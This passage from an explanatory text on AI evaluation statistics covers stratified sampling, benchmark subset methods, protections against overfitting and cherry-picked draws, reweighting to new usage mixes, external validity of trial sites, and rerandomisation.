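The simplest choice is a proportional split, with 160 routine prompts and 40 sensitive ones. This stops the number of sensitive prompts from varying by chance. In the running example, the difference between the two strata accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in outcomes, so the proportional split reduces the variance of the estimate by only about a tenth.

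Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to choose a better split when the standard deviations are known. One more grading in stratum h lowers the variance by roughly Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this amount were larger in one stratum than in the other, the evaluator could reduce the variance by moving a grading there. The amounts are therefore equal at the best split, so nₕ must be proportional to Wₕσₕ. This product is 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 for the routine prompts and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.080 for the sensitive ones. Dividing 200 gradings in that ratio gives 117 and 83, the split used above. The table ignores the finite-pool correction, which would lower the errors by about 1%.

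| Design | Routine | Sensitive | Standard error (points) | Simple random sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 160 | about 40 | 1.63 | 200 |
| Proportional split | 160 | 40 | 1.54 | 222 |
| Neyman allocation | 117 | 83 | 1.36 | 287 |

Neyman allocation needs 87 fewer gradings here, but it relies on standard deviations that the evaluator does not know before the test. If she wrongly thought nearly all the uncertainty lay in the sensitive prompts and graded 40 routine and 160 sensitive ones, her standard error would be 1.88 points, which is larger than it would be without strata. Her estimate would still be unbiased, because the weights depend only on inclusion probabilities that she set. The proportional split is the cautious choice, since it is practically never worse than a simple random sample, even if the strata turn out to be meaningless.

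### How designers build a fixed subset

Designers of fixed subsets start from more detailed knowledge, a table of past results with a row for each earlier model and a column for each question. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) divides the task into two stages. The designer first selects n of the N questions, then finds a rule that predicts a new model's score on all N from its answers to those n.

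Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups questions into clusters on which the earlier models tended to do well or badly together. The designer keeps the most central question of each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta found in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) that the clusters can become very uneven in size. When they selected 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, 47% of the clusters contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of all the questions.

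The cluster weights look like Horvitz–Thompson weights but have a different justification. In a random sample, one prompt can represent 50 because each of the 50 had the same chance of selection, whereas an anchor question can represent the 50 questions in its cluster only if the new model performs similarly on all of them, as the earlier models did.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its two-parameter version, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers, α for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones and β for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is

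P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

For a question with α = 1 and β = 1, a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering correctly and a model of ability 2 has a 73% chance. The designer estimates α and β for each question from past results, clusters the questions by these values and keeps one from each cluster. In some versions she also estimates the new model's ability from its answers and uses the formula to predict its results on the questions it wasn't given. Maia Polo and colleagues reported that 100 questions selected in these ways were enough to accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions.

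Bowyer and colleagues choose questions that are each informative about a model's total score and overlap little with one another. Their method tends to pick questions of medium difficulty, which works well for mid-range models but overestimates the weakest and underestimates the strongest. They warn against using such a subset for a model much better or worse than the earlier models, since it may pass or fail every question.

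*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) selects whole benchmarks instead of single questions. One of its rules, facility location, gives each benchmark a credit equal to its correlation with the most similar benchmark in the selection, with negative correlations counted as zero. The goal is to find the selection with the highest total credit. This total is submodular, meaning that a new benchmark adds less to it the more the selection already contains. If the selection includes one of two nearly identical chemistry tests, the other adds almost nothing. For submodular totals of this kind, adding the best remaining benchmark at each step guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

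Smola points out that the 63% applies to the total computed from estimated correlations, not to the accuracy of predictions for new models. In one table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, two thirds of the scores were missing. The estimated correlations implied that five benchmarks chosen by a related rule would explain 76% of the variance in the others, but on models held out of the estimation, the predictions were worse than guessing each benchmark's average. No selection rule was significantly better than a random choice of benchmarks on that table. On a complete table of 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, facility location did better than random choice. One subject chosen this way explained 86% of the variance in the others, against 75% for a random subject, but with five subjects the gap narrowed to 92% against 89%.

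His rule also did well on several sets of models that appeared after the selection. But when he left a group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted scores on that group no better than random ones did. So even a good selection covers only the kinds of task its designer thought to include.

### Tests against random sampling

Yauney and colleagues asked how large the gap between two models must be before a small subset ranks them correctly. Their minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which the subset ranks the two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. For MMLU, they repeatedly split 366 models at random into two groups. They used the results of one group, treated as earlier models, to build the subsets, and those of the other, treated as new models, to test the subsets.

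With 10 MMLU questions, the smallest gap that could be reliably detected was 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points was much better than the other methods at this size, but no method could reliably detect a gap of less than 3 points. With 500 questions, random sampling and tinyBenchmarks could both detect a gap of 2 points. Random sampling became competitive at about 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks in the study. By 1,000 questions, Anchor Points had become the worst method, which Yauney and colleagues attribute to its uneven clusters.

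Small subsets are least useful for comparing models with similar scores, which developers often need to do. Yauney and colleagues found that 51% of pairs among 32 models of similar size differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably rank such pairs. Adding earlier models to the table of past results helped less than testing the new models on a few more questions.

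A subset can rank models well and still give the wrong scores. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had a larger average error than random sampling but a smaller minimum detectable difference. If a subset overstates every model's score by 5 points, the error cancels when an evaluator compares two models, but not when she must decide whether one model's failure rate is below a safety limit.

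Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the scores themselves, using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each benchmark. In one setup, they chose the new models at random from the same collection as the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models were the worst half on each benchmark and the new ones were the best 30%, which is closer to the situation of a company with a new flagship model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

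| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, regression on past scores | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
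| Random sample, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Past results help much when the models are similar, but most of the benefit comes from the prediction rule. With 50 questions, a regression on a random selection was more accurate than the elaborate selection of tinyBenchmarks. For stronger models, the same regression was off by more than 13 points and hardly improved with 200 questions, because it had learned the relation between answers and scores from weak models. The plain average of a random sample was about equally accurate for similar and stronger models, as expected in theory.

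The corrected average in the last row combines past results with the protection of the draw. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts with the sample average and adds a correction:

estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested cases − average prediction for tested cases)

Suppose that 7% of the evaluator's 200 prompts fail, and that predictions based on earlier models average a 9% failure rate for the tested prompts and 7.5% for the untested ones. Her sample was apparently harder than the rest of the pool, so she lowers her estimate to 7 + 0.98 × (7.5 − 9), or about 5.5%. If the predictions are worthless, the two averages differ only by chance, and the adjustment adds no systematic error. The estimate is exactly unbiased if she fixes the predictions before drawing the sample. Zhang and colleagues fitted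 them to the sampled answers, which leaves a small bias that disappears in large samples. This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 200 questions.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models, but their average errors support this only for stronger models. For similar models, the plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points, while the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50. For stronger models, 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1, and no method did better than 4.0 with 50.

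An evaluator can treat the two arrangements as the two possibilities she faces and work out how sure she must be that the new model resembles the old ones. With 50 questions, the regression has a lower expected error than the plain average only if she is more than about 83% sure, and a lower expected error than the corrected average only if she is more than 96% sure. Someone testing slightly different versions of one model may well be that sure, but a company that has just trained its most capable model should not be.

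Bowyer and colleagues defend careful selection for the first kind of user. Their method, which selects questions and fits a more flexible regression, gave smaller errors than a regression on random questions when they had results from 30 earlier models and used 5% of each benchmark. It performed poorly with very few earlier models. They agree with Zhang and colleagues about stronger models, for which a correction of this kind did best.

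The best evidence for small fixed subsets comes from audio models, which are especially expensive to test. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected the results of 18 such models on about 16,000 examples from 40 tasks. They repeatedly used 12 of the models to select a subset and the other 6 to measure how closely scores on the subset followed scores on the full set. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

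| Examples | Random sample | Anchor Points | Random sample within difficulty bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.797 | 0.608 |
| 30 | 0.784 | 0.884 | 0.811 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.907 | 0.863 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.964 |

Anchor Points was the best of the ten methods at 30 examples or fewer and stayed ahead of random sampling up to 100, but random sampling did better at 200. From 50 examples on, a clustering method that also used the sound and meaning of each example did best. Random examples with a regression did worse here than a plain average, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for similar models. Gan and colleagues suspect that 12 models are too few to learn from. Choosing the examples on which earlier models differed most was worse still, with a correlation of 0.804 at 200 examples.

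The last column of the table shows a compromise that uses past results to define the strata and then draws examples at random within each one. It beat simple random sampling at every sample size, though only slightly at 50 examples or more. An evaluator who does this with known inclusion probabilities can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimate and keep the protection that random sampling gives. With only ten or twenty questions, a random sample is too noisy to be of much use, and a fixed subset is better for roughly ranking familiar models.

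A close match with the full benchmark is also only as useful as the benchmark itself. Gan and colleagues had people hold 10-minute conversations with seven of the models and rate them. The selected subsets and the full set of 16,000 examples both reached a correlation of about 0.85 with those ratings.

### Secrecy and proof of the draw

In all these tests, nobody had tried to do well on the selected questions specifically. Suppose instead that a company fixes every failure among the 200 tested prompts and changes nothing else. On average, it repairs 11 of the 560 failures in the pool. The measured failure rate drops from about 5.6% to zero, while the rate in the pool drops only to 5.5%.

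A random sample protects against overfitting only while it stays hidden from the developer. Once published, even a fairly drawn sample is a fixed subset for any model trained afterwards. Smola warns that developers may overfit to a small selection of benchmarks and recommends running the full set from time to time.

Keeping a fixed subset secret may not be enough either. Bowyer and colleagues' method tends to select the same questions when they rerun it on different earlier models, which they count as an advantage. In a secret test this is a weakness, because a developer with the same public table of results could run the same program and guess many of the questions.

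The obvious remedy is for the evaluator to draw a new sample for each release, so that knowing the old one helps the developer little. If she wants to compare the new model with the previous one, she runs both on the new sample. But if the developer sees each sample of 200 after the test, ten draws will expose about 18% of the 10,000 prompts in the pool, and fifty draws about 64%.

She can slow this down by adding new cases. Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025) describes LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems. Older models attempted 713 or 880 of the problems and newer ones 1,055. Evaluators can't simply compare the averages, because the old and new models faced different problems. Replacing questions with others of the same kind seems to do little harm in itself. When Yauney and colleagues built subsets from one half of a large benchmark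 and used them to predict rankings on the other half, the minimum detectable difference rose by at most half a point.

With a private pool, the evaluator publishes scores but never the prompts. This works best if she can run the model on her own machines, because if she has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Scores also leak some information, since a developer who submits many versions learns which changes raise the score. Limiting submissions reduces this leak.

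Neither secrecy nor fresh prompts prevent a developer from testing many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Arena's rules allowed some companies to test several variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models.

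In the running example, this kind of selection can cut the reported failure rate by more than half. Suppose a company has 27 equally good variants, each with a true failure rate of 5.6%, and the evaluator grades each on its own random sample of 200 prompts. The lowest of the 27 measured failure rates will be about 2.6% on average. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the smallest biases the result downward. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring the company to name one variant before the draw, or by publishing the results for every variant she tested.

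An evaluator can cheat in the same way. If she can grade samples in private, she can try 27 draws and report the one that suits her. Outsiders cannot tell her sample from an honest one. To prove that a sample is honest, she has to commit to the draw before she can know what it will produce.

A computer draws a random sample by feeding a starting number, the seed, into a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same seed, program and list of prompts gets the same sample. Before the test, the evaluator publishes the program, the sample size and a hash of the ordered list of prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals practically nothing about a long file, but nobody can later swap in a different file with the same hash. The developer publishes a hash of the finished model. The seed becomes available only after both have published, and it comes from a source that neither of them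 controls, such as the numbers of a national lottery on a date they agreed in advance. After the test, an auditor with access to the list and the model can check both hashes and repeat the draw.

If no public source is suitable, the two parties can make the seed together. Each picks a secret number and publishes its hash. The number must be long, because anyone could find a number below a million from its hash by trying them all. Once both hashes are public and the model is final, the parties reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose at random. The parties must also agree beforehand what happens if someone refuses to reveal a number. Otherwise, whoever reveals last can work out the sample first and withdraw if it looks unfavourable.

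## Allocating tests when the mix of uses is unknown

A random draw from last year's log, even a provably fair one, cannot show what users will ask next year. In the running example, if half of next year's prompts are sensitive, the failure rate will be 11% instead of 5.6%. An evaluator who graded all 10,000 old prompts would still underestimate it by 5.4 points.

The random draw also protects against hidden differences only as far as last year's proportions still hold. Suppose the model fails mainly on sensitive prompts about children's doses, and nobody has labelled those prompts. A random draw of last year's sensitive prompts will include roughly that year's share of the prompts about children's doses. If the share doubles next year, the change can't be detected from the old log.

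### Reweighting to a new mix

Let q be the share of sensitive prompts among next year's requests, and let r and s be the failure rates that the evaluator measures on routine and sensitive prompts. If the model's behaviour within each stratum stays the same, she can estimate next year's failure rate with a reweighted average:

estimate(q) = (1 − q) × r + q × s

With r = 2% and s = 20%, this gives 5.6% at q = 0.2, 11% at q = 0.5 and 20% at q = 1. She can publish both rates without knowing q, and a hospital chain that expects 70% of its requests to be sensitive can then calculate its own figure, 14.6%.

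Reweighting costs precision, however. Stanford AIMS Lab measures the cost by the effective sample size. Each graded prompt gets a weight w, which is its stratum's share of the new mix divided by its share of the sample, and

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

A sample of 160 routine and 40 sensitive prompts can represent a year in which half the prompts are sensitive if each routine prompt gets a weight of 0.625 and each sensitive prompt a weight of 2.5. The effective sample size is then 128 instead of 200. If all of next year's prompts were sensitive, it would be 40, because the 160 routine gradings would get a weight of zero.

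The evaluator could avoid much of this loss by grading more sensitive prompts from the start, but she has to choose the split before she knows q. The mixes that she is unwilling to rule out form her ambiguity set. It might contain every q from 0 to 1, or only those from 0.1 to 0.5 if she is confident that next year won't be stranger than that. For a split with n₁ routine and n₂ sensitive gradings, the variance of the reweighted estimate is

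variance(q) = (1 − q)² × 0.0196/n₁ + q² × 0.16/n₂

where 0.0196 and 0.16 are the variances of the outcomes in the two strata. As a function of q, this is a U-shaped curve, so its highest point within any range lies at one end of the range. To find the worst-case mix for a split, she only has to check the two ends.

### Three ways to split 200 gradings

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three splits.

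| Routine/sensitive | Expected mix (20% sensitive) | Worst mix, any share | Worst mix, 10% to 50% sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117/83 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 60/140 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 22/178 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The 117/83 split is the Neyman allocation for last year's mix. It has the smallest error if the mix stays the same, but 83 sensitive prompts are too few if most requests become sensitive. The 22/178 split has the smallest worst-case error over all mixes. Its error is about the same whether all prompts are routine or all are sensitive, so moving gradings from one stratum to the other would increase the error at one of these extremes. Equalising the errors requires allocating gradings in proportion to the variance of the outcomes in each stratum, regardless of how common the stratum was last year.

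The 60/140 split gives up 0.2 points at the expected mix and gains one point in the worst case. The evaluator can judge this trade with the λ-weighted score of Banerjee and colleagues, where λ is the weight on the expected mix and the loss here is squared error. At λ = 0.5, the weighted loss is 7.0 squared points for 60/140, 7.5 for 22/178 and 10.6 for 117/83. The 60/140 split remains the best of the three for any λ between about 0.41 and 0.92. The evaluator should choose 117/83 if λ is above that range and 22/178 if it is below. With standard errors as the loss, the range would be 0.31 to 0.81, so the evaluator should also decide how to measure loss.

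The last column of the table shows that a wider ambiguity set isn't always safer. If the share of sensitive prompts is certain to be between 10% and 50%, the 22/178 split has the largest worst-case error of the three. It allots only 22 gradings to routine prompts to guard against an all-sensitive year, which this range rules out, and is therefore less accurate in a mostly routine year, which is still possible. The best split for this range is 52/148, though its worst-case error is barely lower than that of 60/140.

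All three designs combine a fixed split across the strata with a random draw within each one. Randomising the split as well would increase the evaluator's typical error at every mix of uses. Suppose she tossed a coin to decide between grading 117 routine and 83 sensitive prompts, and grading 22 routine and 178 sensitive ones. On average she would grade about 70 routine and 130 sensitive prompts, but if every prompt turned out to be sensitive, her typical error would be 3.8 points, against 3.5 for a fixed split of 70/130. An extra grading helps a small sample more than a large one, so the unlucky tosses would add more error than the lucky ones would remove. Within a stratum, however, she has no labels to guide her, and the random draw protects her there as it did in the whole pool.

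As with Neyman allocation, if the guess about the two failure rates is wrong, the reweighted estimate is still unbiased for any given mix, but another split of the tests might be better.

### A margin of error and a worst-case score

The worst case in the table concerns the precision of an estimate. Evaluators also use "worst case" to mean the model's failure rate under the least favourable mix. If the share of sensitive prompts could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the worst-case failure rate is 11%, at a share of 50%. With the 60/140 split, the standard error of that figure is 1.9 points. Grading 400 prompts in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points, but the worst-case failure rate would still be 11%. To lower that rate, the company has to improve the model or find a good reason to narrow the range of possible shares.

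The mix of uses where the estimate is least precise can be at the opposite end of the range from the mix where the model fails most often. With the 22/178 split, the estimate is least precise when 10% of prompts are sensitive, which is where the model's failure rate is lowest, at 3.8%.

Both the worst-case estimate and its standard error matter for a decision about release. Suppose the company has promised that the failure rate will stay below 12% for any plausible mix of users. A worst-case estimate of 11% is below that limit, but with a standard error of 1.9 points the true figure could easily be 13% or 14%.

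### Distributionally robust evaluation

Distributionally robust evaluation reports a model's highest loss across a stated set of distributions, usually alongside its average loss. The set can consist of named subgroups, such as languages or topics, in which case the reported loss is that of the worst subgroup. Alternatively, it can include every distribution within a stated distance of the observed one.

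A common measure of distance is the average squared difference between the weights w and 1, which statisticians call the chi-squared distance D. Moving from 20% to 50% sensitive prompts gives the routine prompts in the pool a weight of 0.625 and the sensitive ones a weight of 2.5, so

D = 0.8 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.2 × (2.5 − 1)² = 0.5625

This distance also determines how much precision a proportional sample loses, because its effective size is n/(1 + D), or 128 for 200 gradings.

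The worst case depends heavily on what may vary within that distance. If only the mix of the two strata can change, the worst failure rate at D = 0.5625 is the familiar 11%. If every single prompt may become more or less common, the least favourable distribution puts extra weight on exactly the prompts that the model fails. For moderate distances, the worst failure rate is then

p + √(D × p(1 − p))

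where p is the failure rate in the pool. With p = 0.056, this comes to about 23%, more than twice as much at the same distance. With no limit on the distance, next year's users might send nothing except prompts that the model fails, and any model with a single failure would have a worst-case score of 100%. Such a set is useless for comparing models.

Named subgroups avoid this problem but create another when the samples are small. Suppose an evaluator divides 200 gradings equally among 20 topics, and the model fails on 10% of the prompts in every topic. With ten gradings per topic, some topics will look worse than others by chance, and the highest measured failure rate will be about 30% on average, three times the true rate. To report the worst subgroup's failure rate accurately, she needs fewer subgroups, more gradings in each, or a second sample from the subgroup that came out worst.

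Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, look for uneven performance without using named subgroups. They tested 36 language models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they clustered the questions on which it gave similar probabilities to the possible answers, then calculated its accuracy in each cluster. They gave more weight to clusters that were larger or whose accuracy was closer to the model's overall accuracy. Their measure, HARMONY, is the entropy of these weights, which measures how evenly they are spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

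To test whether low HARMONY scores were a warning sign, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed overly similar questions from each benchmark and recalculated the models' accuracy. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, but shifted substantially on those with low HARMONY. The shifts were often statistically significant on one of these, a set of biomedical questions called PubMedQA. The comparison is not quite even, because the procedure removed as little as 5% of the questions from the benchmarks with the highest HARMONY and up to half from those with the lowest, though the researchers also examined how sensitive their results were to the pruning rate. HARMONY fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in Gemma and OLMo.

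HARMONY does not show how large the differences between clusters are. In the running example, with the routine and sensitive prompts as the two clusters, it is about 0.39. It would still be 0.39 if the model failed on 60% of sensitive prompts instead of 20%, because the formula measures each cluster's deviation relative to the typical spread between clusters. An evaluator can therefore use HARMONY to detect that an average hides differences, but she also needs the separate failure rates. Uzunoğlu and colleagues likewise recommend it as a complement to results for each subdomain. They also stress that it describes unevenness inside a benchmark, not robustness to an outside change. A benchmark with a high HARMONY score may still leave out most of what users do.

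### Differences that the weights miss

Reweighting can correct only for differences that somebody has recorded or that a computer can detect in the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when other differences remain. Some of these omitted variables lie outside the text, such as who wrote a prompt. Others are in the text but are lost when a computer turns the text into a list of numbers.

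Their evaluator has graded answers from an old source of prompts and only ungraded prompts from a new one. She reweights the old results and uses a second model to predict the losses, a combination similar to the corrected average for random samples. To the result, Lin and colleagues add an allowance for omitted variables:

worst-case loss = reweighted estimate + S × σ × ν

σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the recorded features. ν is the square root of the average squared weight, so it grows as the new prompts become less like the old ones. S is the assumed strength of the omitted variables. It combines how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, how much they would change the weights, and how strongly these two effects are correlated.

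The evaluator can calculate σ and ν from her data, but not S. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a feature she does have, measuring how much its absence matters, and using the result as a guide to how much missing features might matter. In the running example with half the prompts sensitive, σ × ν is about 27 percentage points, so the worst-case failure rate would rise from 11% to 12.6% with S = 0.06 and to about 33% with S = 0.8.

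Lin and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The old source was MATH, a public collection that the model had probably seen in training. The new sources were two altered versions of MATH, one that changed surface details such as numbers and one that changed the logic of the problems. The standard reweighted estimate was too optimistic for both, especially for the version with altered logic. Some of the older text models that they used to compute the weights barely distinguished the original problems from those with altered logic, so an evaluator who relied on these models would have made almost no correction.

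With a large enough S, the worst-case estimate matched the model's true performance. But Lin and colleagues found that value of S by comparing the estimate with the true answers, which an evaluator would not have before deployment. The experiment therefore confirms that omitted variables can explain the gap, but it does not show that an evaluator would have chosen the right S in advance.

They also trained simple models to minimise the worst-case loss, and found that too much caution reduced performance under the new distribution. Performance was best at an S of about 0.8 for judging how positive a sentence was and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech, and it declined above those values.

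These two values, also used in the running example, differ by a factor of 13, so a value that suits one task can be far too conservative for another.

Some groups are missing from the old data. Suppose 5% of next year's prompts are in a language that never appeared in the log. If the other 95% have last year's failure rate, the overall rate will be between 5.3%, if the model passes every prompt in the new language, and 10.3%, if it fails them all. Reweighting the old prompts can't narrow that range, so the evaluator would have to collect some prompts in the new language or argue from what she knows about similar ones.

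### Choosing where to experiment

External validity is economists' term for whether a result holds in a new setting. In *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg argue that decisions about new settings remain inherently subjective, even when experimenters can collect large samples. For example, two evaluators who have graded all 10,000 prompts may still disagree about how next year's users will use the system.

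Other economists have asked whether choosing experimental sites carefully can reduce the problem. Suppose a company wants to offer a medical chatbot to 40 hospitals but can run a full trial at only two. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, choose the trial sites that minimise the largest possible regret. They assume the decision-maker can put a limit C on how much the treatment's effect may differ between any two sites. The limit might be larger for hospitals that differ more in size or patients.

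Suppose a hospital has no trial, and the trial at the most similar hospital finds an effect of about zero. If C is the limit on how much the effects at the two hospitals can differ, the true effect at the first could be as high as +C or as low as −C. Adopting the chatbot fully or rejecting it risks a regret of C, while giving it to a random half of the patients risks at most C/2. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret over all sites is half the average limit between each site and its nearest trial site. This holds if each limit exceeds about 1.25 times the largest relevant standard error of the trial estimates, and if the limits are consistent with one another, so that two sites which both resemble a third cannot differ too much.

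Choosing the best k trial sites is then the k-median problem from computer science, which is like placing k warehouses to minimise the total distance to all customers. Each site uses only the results from its nearest trial site. Averaging over several trials would reduce random error, but it would bring in results from less similar sites, and in the worst case the added bias would outweigh that reduction.

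Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Bangladesh that taught rural families to receive money from migrant relatives by mobile phone. They compared 41 migration routes on 13 characteristics, such as household income and distance. The best single site was a different route from the original, with characteristics closer to those of the other routes. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, had studied the same choice with a single prior built from an economic model, and their best site was a third route. When each method chose two sites, the pair from the single-prior method ranked 455th of 820 on the minimax-regret measure, with a total distance 17% above the minimum.

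None of this requires randomisation, although many experimenters believe that choosing sites at random makes results more general. Randomising the split of 200 gradings was pointless because the evaluator could divide them between strata. But if she can run a trial at only one of two hospitals, a lottery may be her only way to hedge. Montiel Olea and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example with two sites, in which the best fixed choice has a worst-case regret 60% higher than that of the best lottery. As in the dispute with Kasy, this assumes that the worst case is fixed before the draw.

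A good lottery need not give every site the same chance. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculated nearly optimal probabilities for three candidate sites in Bangladesh. Their algorithm starts with equal probabilities, then repeatedly finds the pattern of effects that causes the most regret and lowers the probability of the sites that do badly under it. It averages the results over many rounds. The most representative site received a probability close to 1 when the decision concerned only one other route, and about 0.6 with 15 or 38 routes.

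The evidence on choosing sites purely at random is mixed. Gechter and colleagues report large losses from basing policy on randomly chosen sites, compared with the best sites under their prior. But in *AExGym* (2024), a collection of test problems for adaptive experiments, random choice did better than a standard optimal design at predicting whether a treatment would help or harm at sites without a trial. Predictions from random sites improved steadily as the number of sites grew, while those from the optimal design stagnated. A design that relies on a statistical model can apparently do worse than random choice when the model predicts the remaining sites poorly.

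Minimax regret still has the subjective element that Banerjee and colleagues describe, because somebody has to set the limits on how much sites may differ. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, for example, assumed that if the original trial's estimate of 9.2 percentage points was correct, the effect would not be negative even on the least similar route. That assumption is reasonable, but the trial didn't test it. The k-median method requires somewhat less judgement, since doubling every limit leaves the choice of sites unchanged. The decision-maker only has to judge which sites are more alike, although that depends on how much weight she gives each characteristic.

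Banerjee and colleagues propose that experimenters make such judgements openly, which they call structured speculation. According to a World Bank blog post on their work, experimenters should label their speculation clearly, cover external validity systematically, and make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. For the chatbot, the evaluator could predict in writing before launch that 30% to 50% of the hospital chain's prompts will be sensitive and that the failure rate will be between 7% and 11%. After a month of use, the company can grade a random sample of real requests to check both predictions.

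## Rerandomisation: drawing several times and keeping a balanced draw

A random draw protects an evaluator against unrecorded differences between participants, but it can still leave the groups unbalanced on recorded ones. Suppose 20 of the 60 junior programmers in the coding-assistant trial have used a similar tool before. A fair draw puts ten of them in each group on average, but in about 5% of draws one group gets 14 or more. The more covariates there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be unbalanced. Morgan and Rubin (2012) point out in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* that an experimenter who tests ten independent covariates at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding a significant difference on at least one.

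She can see such an imbalance before the trial starts, so she can draw again. Donald Rubin recalls that his adviser, William Cochran, once asked Fisher about this, and Fisher replied that he would of course rerandomise if the experiment had not yet begun. Many economists who run field trials also rerandomise, though Banerjee and colleagues note that many don't report it.

### Three ways to draw again

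The first method is to keep the best of K draws. The experimenter chooses K in advance, makes K random assignments that each give the assistant to thirty programmers, and uses the most balanced one. *Asymptotic Theory of the Best-Choice Rerandomization using the Mahalanobis Distance* (Wang and Li, 2023) lists thirteen recent studies that explicitly used this method.

In Morgan and Rubin's method, the experimenter sets a limit on imbalance and redraws until an assignment meets it. Stricter limits take more draws. If 5% of all assignments meet the limit, the experimenter needs 20 draws on average, and if only 0.1% do, 1,000.

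Alternatively, she can make, say, 10,000 assignments, rank them by balance and pick one of the best 500 (5%) at random. This is practically the same as redrawing until an assignment is at least as balanced as the 500th. Keeping the best of 100 draws is stricter. The assignment she keeps is among the best 5% of all assignments with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average it ranks at about the top 1%.

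With all three methods, the choice depends only on covariates recorded before the trial, never on the results.

None of these methods works unmodified if participants or live requests arrive one at a time. For that case, Banerjee and colleagues have the experimenter draw K complete plans beforehand, each made by tossing a coin for everyone who might arrive. When someone arrives, the experimenter considers only the plans that match all the assignments so far, and picks whichever treatment they allow that gives better balance. If the plans are independent, about half of the remaining ones are ruled out at each arrival, so 100 plans leave a choice for only about seven people. The plans may also overlap, in which case more of them remain usable for longer and the guarantee described below still holds.

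### The Mahalanobis distance

To rank assignments, the experimenter needs a single number for the imbalance on all covariates together. Most of this literature uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how surprising the differences between two groups would be under simple random assignment. In symbols,

M = dᵀV⁻¹d

where d is the list of differences between the two groups' covariate averages, and V is the table of variances and covariances that these differences have over all possible random assignments. With one covariate, M is the difference divided by its standard error, squared. With two covariates whose differences are z₁ and z₂ standard errors, and whose correlation is ρ,

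M = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the treated programmers are older and more experienced than the others, by 1.5 standard errors on each measure. If age and experience were uncorrelated, M would be 4.5. With a correlation of 0.8, M is 2.5, because the difference in age largely accounts for the difference in experience. If the treated group were older but less experienced by the same amounts, M would be 22.5 at that correlation, since this combination rarely happens by chance.

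The Mahalanobis distance does not change if the experimenter records experience in months instead of years. Morgan and Rubin warn that setting a separate limit for each covariate, though it seems simpler, can worsen the balance of some combinations of covariates. The Mahalanobis distance treats all covariates as equally important, which is a drawback if the experimenter knows that experience matters far more than age. For such cases, *Fast Rerandomization for Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments* (2026) recommends a criterion that prioritises the important covariates.

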